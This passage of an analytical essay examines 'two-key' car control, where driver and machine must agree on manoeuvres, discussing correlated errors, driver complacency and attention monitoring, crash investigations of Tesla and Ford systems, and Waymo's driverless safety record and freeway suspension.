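A rule that accepted a label only when both networks agreed would settle 76.7% of the images, and about 14% of the accepted labels would be wrong. The more accurate network alone has an error rate of 25.2%, so agreement makes a label more reliable but does not guarantee that it is correct. Fridman and colleagues report that their method lowers the overall error to 10.7%, assuming that a human labels every disputed image correctly. They did not test this with people.

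A driver and a machine learn to see in very different ways, so their errors probably coincide less often than those of two networks trained on the same images. The size of this difference depends on the road, the weather, the sensors, and whether the driver still judges the situation independently of the machine.

### Glare, fog and hidden cars

Conditions outside the car cause some joint errors. A driver and a camera both depend on visible light, so glare, fog and dust can impair both. At roadworks, old lane markings that are still visible can lead both towards the wrong lane. A lorry ahead can hide a stopped car from both until the lorry swerves.

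NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Teslas under supervised automation. The cars had met conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust, which NHTSA describes as relatively common in everyday driving. The system relies only on cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, it failed to detect that its view had deteriorated, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 the agency upgraded its investigation of about 2.4 million cars to a more detailed engineering analysis.

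These crashes cannot be used to estimate ρ because they include only occasions when nobody prevented the collision. They leave out every driver who squinted into the sun, recognised the hazard and braked. The summary also does not record what the nine drivers could see.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US transport accident investigators, describes two other crashes, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free supervised automation. In February 2024, one hit a stationary car in San Antonio at 75 miles per hour. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 72 miles per hour, in roadworks with a limit of 45. Three people died in the two crashes. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered.

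Both crashes happened at night, just after a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle. The investigators judged that the Fords' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark. The drivers ahead avoided the stopped cars, so the hazard was visible to a person. The Ford drivers missed it partly because both had disengaged from driving while the automation was working.

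### Errors that one party passes to the other

A driver who approves a manoeuvre because the machine proposed it adds a second key but not a second judgement. Let b be the share of proposals that the driver approves without checking, and let f_m be the chance that the machine proposes an action when it is dangerous. Then

P(dangerous manoeuvre goes ahead) = f_m × (b + (1 − b) × f_h)

With the example's error rates and a b of 20%, this is about 0.0042, or 42 per 10,000 occasions instead of 2. One careless approval in five causes more joint errors than a correlation of 0.2. A b of that size is plausible, since 11 of the 36 drivers who approved automatic overtaking in the JARI simulator had not looked in the mirror.

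Reliance on the machine can also make the driver's own proposals less careful. A driver who expects the machine to refuse any dangerous lane change may stop looking before turning the wheel. If the driver stopped checking altogether, the car would make the 2% of dangerous lane changes that the machine fails to refuse, compared with 1% for a careful driver without the machine. The month-long Tsukuba study could hardly have detected such a decline in checking, because its drivers met four hazards in every session and had good reason to stay alert.

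Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a car's good performance makes people worse at supervising it. Drivers stay ready to brake if a car stops at only half of all stop signs, but after it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any will be ready when it drives past the thousandth. The argument is based on long experience with automation, not on measurements in cars.

Even if Koopman is right, a better machine can still reduce joint errors. Suppose its dangerous proposals fall from 2% to 0.2% and the driver becomes so complacent that b rises from 20% to 90%. The share of dangerous manoeuvres that go ahead still falls from 0.42% to 0.18%. But the driver then stops only about one dangerous proposal in ten, and nearly all of the safety comes from the machine.

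Recent measurements suggest that drivers pay less attention to some driving tasks under automation. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) compared drivers' gaze in a simulator during manual driving, automated driving and the transitions between them. Drivers looked at a tablet significantly more often under automation than during manual driving, and they checked the speedometer less. Ignoring the speedometer is reasonable while the machine controls the speed. Looking at the tablet is more worrying, although a count of glances does not measure how long they lasted.

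The San Antonio car recorded the length of each of the driver's glances. In the last five seconds before the crash, the car travelled 167 metres while he looked at the central screen for four seconds in total and at the road for one, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The NTSB estimates that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later said that he had definitely been paying attention. One crash can't show how drivers generally behave, but the investigators also cite several on-road studies in which drivers using supervised automation looked away for longer and did more unrelated tasks than when driving by hand.

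A record of joint errors does not reveal whether both parties found the situation difficult or one relied on the other. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, met this problem in breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on X-ray films for a human reader. They measure the connection between the two as

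t = P(human fails | machine fails) − P(human fails | machine succeeds)

A large t may mean that readers follow the software, or that some films are hard for both. A driving experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same dangerous gap to two groups of drivers, one with a mistaken proposal from the machine and one without. Any extra errors in the first group would come from reliance on the machine.

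### Sensors that fail on different occasions

In a two-key system, the machine's accuracy when the driver is wrong matters more than its average accuracy. In the low-sun example, suppose that adding a radar, which does not depend on visible light, cuts the machine's errors in low sun from 60% to 6%. Joint errors then fall from 31 to 4 per 10,000, and the machine's average error rate falls to 1.4%. If engineers instead cut its errors on all other occasions from 1.4% to 0.14%, its average error rate falls further, to 0.7%, but joint errors fall only from 31 to 30 per 10,000.

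Strigini and colleagues found the same pattern using illustrative figures for cancer screening. Making the software ten times less likely to miss a cancer on the easy 90% of films lowered the share of cancers missed by software and reader together from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowered it to 17.1%.

Cars with both radar and cameras have been on the road for years, but this remedy's effect on joint errors is less certain. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, and the most useful comparison would be between crash rates with and without it, but NHTSA does not give those rates. The BlueCruise Fords used more than one kind of sensor and still did not brake. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, using different instruments makes the sensors less likely to fail together, but this benefit does not extend to design faults in the software that interprets their signals.

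### Asking the driver first

Using different sensors doesn't stop a driver from approving by habit. One answer is to get the driver's judgement before revealing the machine's. Strigini and colleagues describe this procedure for X-ray films, where the reader examines the film alone, then looks at the software's marks and reconsiders. They think this protects the reader's judgement from bias better than showing the film and the marks together, but they doubt that busy readers would keep to it.

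In driver-initiated lane changes, the driver already judges the situation before seeing the machine's assessment. For a manoeuvre that the machine would propose, the car could first ask the driver whether the left lane is free, then show its own assessment after the answer. The support for asking first comes from the work on screening, not from trials in cars. Drivers would also soon learn that the car asks about the left lane when it is about to propose moving there, so the question would reveal the proposal before they answered.

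Asking first takes a few seconds, which is acceptable for overtaking but not for an emergency. It also does not remove shared causes of error. When the driver and the machine judge separately in low sun, their judgments are independent only in the sense of the table's first row, where both are wrong 30% of the time.

### Monitoring the driver's attention

Many production cars already monitor the driver with a camera, and the Ford crashes exposed two weaknesses in one such system, BlueCruise. It warned drivers after they had looked away continuously for five seconds. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, this first warning was only visual, and a stronger one followed three seconds later. A brief glance at the road normally restarted the count. The San Antonio driver received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and looked up just often enough in the last five seconds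 to avoid a third. The system rated him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

The Philadelphia driver, who was impaired by substance use, had probably been looking at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. In a similar car, NTSB had a person look at a phone in that position. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, because its camera sits on the steering column and could not see the phone.

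The investigators want monitoring systems to add up short glances away over a longer period and to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, already requires cars to detect accumulated glances for its top rating. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road would each have met the 200-millisecond minimum in UN Regulation No. 171.

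Regulation No. 171 now requires a gaze check for driver-confirmed manoeuvres. If this check caught 80% of the careless approvals in the earlier example, b would fall from 20% to 4% and dangerous manoeuvres from 42 to 10 per 10,000. It would still miss drivers who looked without taking anything in. Koopman adds that the car should also act on the inattention it detects, by driving more cautiously and stopping safely if the driver does not respond.

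### Test proposals that the driver should refuse

Eye monitoring measures attention only indirectly. A car could test the driver's judgement by occasionally proposing a manoeuvre it will not carry out, such as a change into an occupied lane, and warning the driver if they approve it. The argument for this test is based on reasoning rather than trials in cars.

Testing drivers with deliberately bad proposals is attractive mainly because it makes bad proposals less rare. If a driver receives five proposals a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a real mistake comes up about every 200 days. Making one in every 50 proposals a test would give the driver something to refuse every ten days. The tests would be intended to change how the driver behaves. Strigini and colleagues worry about the same effect in trials of screening software, which may change how readers behave because they include far more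 cancers than real screening does.

The tests could identify careless drivers faster than they could confirm careful ones. A driver who approved three of the first five test proposals would clearly not be checking. But a driver who refused 20 in a row, over 200 days, could still be approving up to about 14% of bad proposals (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Confirming a rate below 1% would take about 300 tests, or eight years.

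False proposals could also do harm. Drivers would learn from them that the machine makes absurd suggestions, and a driver who distrusts it may refuse good ones or switch it off. A false proposal might also startle a driver into braking or swerving, so the car could run these tests only with plenty of room around it.

The harder limitation is that the machine can test the driver only with proposals it has already identified as dangerous. It can propose moving into an occupied lane on a clear day, when the driver can easily recognise the mistake, but it can't deliberately recreate a case where glare hides a car from its own camera. A driver could therefore pass every test and still approve a lane change into that hidden car.

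## What the approach offers over full autonomy

Two-key control lets a carmaker use a machine that recognises some dangers well but is not yet fit to drive alone. A driverless car has to be safe without any human help. But it needs nobody's agreement, so it cannot get into a deadlock with a driver or act on a driver's careless approval.

### A machine that need not be safe alone

A machine that reliably detects cars in the blind spot but cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals could not drive through a city by itself. It could already check lane changes, though, because the driver would deal with the officer. Naser and colleagues make a similar case for parallel autonomy, which they see as a way to reach full automation by solving the safety problem first. They argue that people are good at active control and poor at monitoring, so it is better for the human to drive and the machine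 to monitor.

A driver who keeps driving also stays in practice. In a 1958 laboratory experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. Those who came back a year or two later did worse than at the end of their training, but caught up within about 15 minutes. A driver who is out of practice could spend 15 minutes relearning on a quiet road, but wouldn't have that time when taking over in an emergency.

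The evidence that automation itself erodes skill is weaker. In a flight simulator, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft. Some Tesla drivers told interviewers they felt uncomfortable or a little scared in an ordinary car once they were used to Autopilot. A proper test would compare people who give up automation for a long period with people who keep using it, but such a test is hard to arrange.

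Two-key control preserves only the skills that the driver still uses. Drivers get plenty of practice at steering if they steer while the machine checks, but not if they only approve the machine's manoeuvres.

### Is the car never worse than its driver?

Naser and colleagues write that the machine can refrain from acting when it is uncertain what to do, so the car "should be no worse than the human driver alone". Under a two-key rule, an uncertain machine would agree by default, leaving the decision to the driver.

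In the earlier example, the machine wrongly refuses 10% of required actions and wrongly supports 2% of dangerous ones. Suppose it is now unsure in 20% of cases, including nine in ten of those it would have got wrong. Its wrong refusals fall from 10% to 1%. But it also lets through every dangerous command when it is unsure, so its wrong approvals rise from 2% to 20.2%.

| Who decides | Dangerous commands per 10,000 occasions when the action is dangerous | Missed actions per 10,000 occasions when the action is required |
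|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 100 | 500 |
| Two keys, machine always decides | 2 | 1,450 |
| Two keys, unsure machine leaves it to the driver | 20 | 595 |

If the machine does nothing when it is unsure, the second key adds 95 missed actions instead of 950, and it still prevents 80 dangerous commands, compared with 98. The car still misses more required actions than the driver would alone, because the machine is sometimes sure but wrong. In those cases, the MIT car could do further harm because it takes over the steering when it disagrees with the driver.

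The claim also assumes that people drive as carefully with the machine as without it. If the machine always decides, the driver's rate of dangerous commands can rise from 1% to 50% before the car carries out more of them than it did without the machine. If the machine leaves the decision to the driver when its confidence is low, the limit is only about 5%. Both limits would be lower if the driver and the machine tended to make mistakes in the same situations.

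Drivers change their behaviour when the car shares the steering. In a simulator study that de Winter and colleagues cite, people averaged 113.3 kilometres per hour with shared steering and 105.7 without it. The higher speed gives the car about 15% more kinetic energy in a crash. The experimenters prevented the increase by weakening the steering support above a set speed. The second party can also interfere, as it did in the obstacle experiment.

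A two-key car could still be safer on average than its driver alone if it prevents more harm than it adds. Showing that would take months of trials with real drivers, because having the machine do nothing when it is unsure does not stop it from making mistakes when it is confident, or stop the driver from becoming less careful.

### How many crashes a second key could prevent

A machine that can only refuse prevents only crashes that begin with a dangerous command. If s is the share of crashes caused by such commands, and c is the share of those commands that the machine catches, then

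share of crashes avoided ≤ s × c

Figures on the causes of crashes usually come from a US survey of 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007. The survey covers crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing (Mueller, 2022, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*). Investigators gave each crash a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the last event in the chain that led to it.

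NHTSA (2015) assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of the crashes, but states that it did not intend to blame any driver. It attributed 41% of these cases to recognition errors, 33% to decision errors and 11% to performance errors.

These categories do not separate wrong actions from failures to act. Recognition errors include distraction and failing to look properly. A driver who fails to look might run into a queue, which is a failure to act, or pull out in front of a lorry, which is a wrong action. The value of s therefore depends on how many recognition errors end in a wrong action. The survey's summary does not give this number, so the table uses three assumptions about it.

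| Recognition errors that end in a wrong action | Crashes caused by dangerous commands (s) | Most it could prevent, catching 50% | Most it could prevent, catching 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 21% | 33% |
| Half | 61% | 30% | 49% |
| All | 80% | 40% | 64% |

The calculation counts every decision and performance error as a wrong action and leaves out the crashes that wrong refusals would cause, so the real benefit would be smaller. The survey also describes traffic of 20 years ago, before most cars could brake by themselves.

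A car that requires the driver and machine to agree on some actions can still let either one brake alone, which can prevent some crashes that begin with a missed action. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, and Waymo, the driverless taxi company, estimates that these make up about a quarter of all crashes. This adds roughly 12% of all crashes to those the two-key rule prevents, though the rule might have prevented some of them anyway.

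*Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, from the US road safety institute IIHS, uses the same survey to conclude that driverless cars' better perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent only about a third of crashes. Gardner Web's *IIHS* attributes nearly one in four driver-related crashes to problems of sensing and perception, and another 10% to incapacitation. To avoid the rest, developers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

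Enforcing the speed limit is easier in a driverless car than in a two-key car. A passenger may not notice that a driverless taxi is keeping to the limit, but a driver notices at once when the accelerator stops responding at the limit, and may switch the system off.

### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 implied by the company's benchmark for human drivers. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% lower than the benchmark.

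| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's own crash rate differs little between cities, so the percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo calculates this benchmark from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It then raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes in which an airbag inflated, and the reduction for those is also 82%.

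The improvement is largest at intersections, where drivers most often pull out or turn at the wrong moment. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These counts cover crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver ran into the taxi.

An independent analysis supports the main result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Excluding duplicate reports and minor scrapes, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They also had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police overall, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so this safety record applies only to Waymo.

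Waymo's record also has limits as a comparison for two-key control. It covers surface streets in cities without much snow, and it includes too few miles to give a separate result on deaths. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, whereas a two-key car would be new and might have a sober driver. Over 25 million miles, however, Waymo had 90% fewer insurance claims for injuries than human drivers of recent models, which suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

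Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, places this incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

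Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had already done so in May after similar incidents, and had gradually restored the service from late July. The company says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. To return, it must show regulators that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The 82% figure excludes freeways, so the suspension does not contradict it. But the suspension shows the kind of error that a human with a second key might catch, because most people easily understand a row of cones or a police car weaving across the lanes. The first corrections did not work, which became clear only after two rounds of incidents. Bryan Reimer, a vehicle researcher at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, also cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so past miles are an imperfect guide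 to today's cars.

On city streets, though, two-key control looks weaker than full autonomy. Under the most generous assumption in the earlier table, even a machine that caught every dangerous command would prevent at most 80% of crashes, less than the reduction Waymo has already achieved. The 80% figure is based on the causes of towaway crashes, while Waymo's covers all injury crashes in five urban areas. But realistic estimates for two-key control are so much lower that this difference is unlikely to change which approach prevents more crashes.

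Two-key control can make up some of its safety gap with driverless cars by reaching more cars. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, nearly 12,000 times Waymo's total to date. If two-key control prevented 10% of crashes in every car, driverless cars that prevented 82% would have to cover about an eighth of all miles to prevent as many crashes. This assumes that all miles are equally risky and that drivers leave the system on.

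### Watching without having to agree

Ordinary buyers can already get cars with supervised automation. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

The effect of these risks on the number of crashes is much less clear than for driverless taxis. US carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies between July 2021 and May 2022, according to de Winter and colleagues. Without the miles driven, we can't tell from that count whether the systems prevent more crashes than they cause. Drivers use supervised automation mostly where driving is easy, so a useful comparison would match similar cars on the same kinds of road with it on and off.

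Experiments show how supervision can fail. In a simulator study by Flemisch and others, the automation stopped working just before a bend. Everyone who had been supervising it left the road, while drivers who shared the steering with the machine stayed in their lane. In another study, people braked later in an emergency after using automation that always worked than after using automation that worked half the time.

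A two-key rule would help with some of these failures, depending on what it covers. If it covers only lane changes, the car still steers itself the rest of the time while the driver only watches. The BlueCruise cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit stationary vehicles without changing lanes, so asking their drivers to approve lane changes would have made no difference. To help in crashes like these, the rule would have to keep the driver involved in the steering all the time.

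### Sharing or trading control

For ten years, de Winter and colleagues have staged a debate for their students about whether drivers should take part all the time. David Abbink argues for shared control through forces on the steering wheel, Joost de Winter argues for traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink argues that as long as drivers are legally expected to correct the machine at any moment, they should feel what it is doing and keep steering with it. Trading control works in aircraft because airlines select, train and pair their pilots, who usually have more time to respond. Most drivers are amateurs with only seconds to respond. Abbink accepts traded control once a carmaker can take responsibility for what the machine does.

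De Winter replies that shared control brings little benefit and still allows human error. On a narrow simulated road, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. He also asks what happens when the machine steers to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. Under shared control, they push against each other through the wheel. A two-key rule settles this dispute by keeping the car in its lane.

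De Winter's best evidence concerns emergencies. In a simulator, automated steering either avoided a pedestrian or, to imitate a fault, steered into oncoming traffic. He assumes that it works in 99% of emergencies and steers into traffic in the other 1%. For every 1,000 emergencies, he calculates 10 collisions if the machine steers alone, 55 if it guides the driver strongly and 228 if it guides the driver weakly. He finds that letting the machine act alone would cause fewer collisions than sharing control even if it steered into traffic in a quarter of emergencies.

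These figures are strong evidence against requiring agreement for an emergency swerve, but they cover only situations that are already emergencies. They leave out the danger of a machine swerving on an empty road because of a false alarm. Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the dispute because they act only in rare cases beyond a driver's ability. De Winter objects that this removes the clearest successes of traded control from the comparison.

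Petermeijer finds little evidence for Abbink's assumption that drivers with their hands on the wheel keep their minds on the road. Petermeijer also finds De Winter's appeal to human error weak, because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so most crashes count as their fault. In a test-track study that used the same steering algorithm under both arrangements, the car passed uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers preferred shared control in that situation, though they had to push against the wheel to correct the path.

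As a compromise, he favours traded control on simple, structured roads where the machine can give plenty of warning, shared control where its limits are less clear, and manual driving in the most complex city traffic. Events since 2022 fit this only partly. Waymo's strong record is in cities, and it lost its freeway permission over roadworks and police traffic control. A lane closure can make a simple motorway difficult, and a city street may be easier for a machine that has driven it thousands of times.

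Waymo's success supports de Winter's view that machines would learn to handle complex places. Abbink objects to making a human responsible for a machine's failures, and Waymo's success does not refute that objection because its passengers have no such responsibility.

### Proof, liability and access

| | Two-key control | Supervised automation | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker should show | Wrong refusals are rare and drivers stay careful | People notice and correct the machine's errors | The car is safe with nobody ready to take over |
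| Who is likely to answer for an error | The driver, but perhaps the maker after a wrong refusal | Usually the driver | Usually the company |
| Who can use it | People who can drive | People who can drive | Anyone the service accepts, where it operates |
| Effort | Driving, or judging each proposal | Constant watching | None |

Makers of driverless cars have the most to prove about safety, because no driver makes up for what the machine cannot do. Before Waymo releases its cars, it prepares a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. In 2026 California added stricter safety-readiness criteria and new standards for the staff who assist the cars remotely to its permit process, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

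A two-key system is easier to test than full autonomy in one respect. The MIT Prius has a mode in which the computer reads the driver's signals without changing them. A carmaker could use such a mode in thousands of ordinary cars to record when the machine would have refused a driver's action, and check whether the action turned out well. This would measure wrong refusals without blocking anyone. It would not show how drivers behave once they know the machine will stop them, so the carmaker would still need trials in which the machine can refuse.

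Liability is simplest when nobody in the car is driving, because there is no driver to share the blame. California now lets police cite the company for a driverless car's traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, though a citation does not decide who pays after a crash.

Under two-key control, a crash after a dangerous command involves two mistakes, the driver's and the machine's. UN Regulation No. 171 leaves responsibility with the driver for the manoeuvres it covers. This rule is harder to defend if the driver tried to swerve and the car refused. The public might still blame such a driver. In a study that Abbink cites, people blamed the driver more than the manufacturer for a crash after the automation suddenly failed, if the driver could in principle have prevented it. A two-key car would therefore need to record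 each party's commands and refusals, so that a court could tell a driver who did nothing from one whom the machine had stopped.

The two approaches differ most in who can use them and where. Two-key control doesn't help people who are blind, too young to drive or too drunk to drive safely, because it requires a competent driver as well as the machine. Driverless taxis can carry people who cannot drive, and Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, but only within its service areas. Someone who lives far from those areas and can drive can use a two-key car anywhere the machine works, but still has to drive it.
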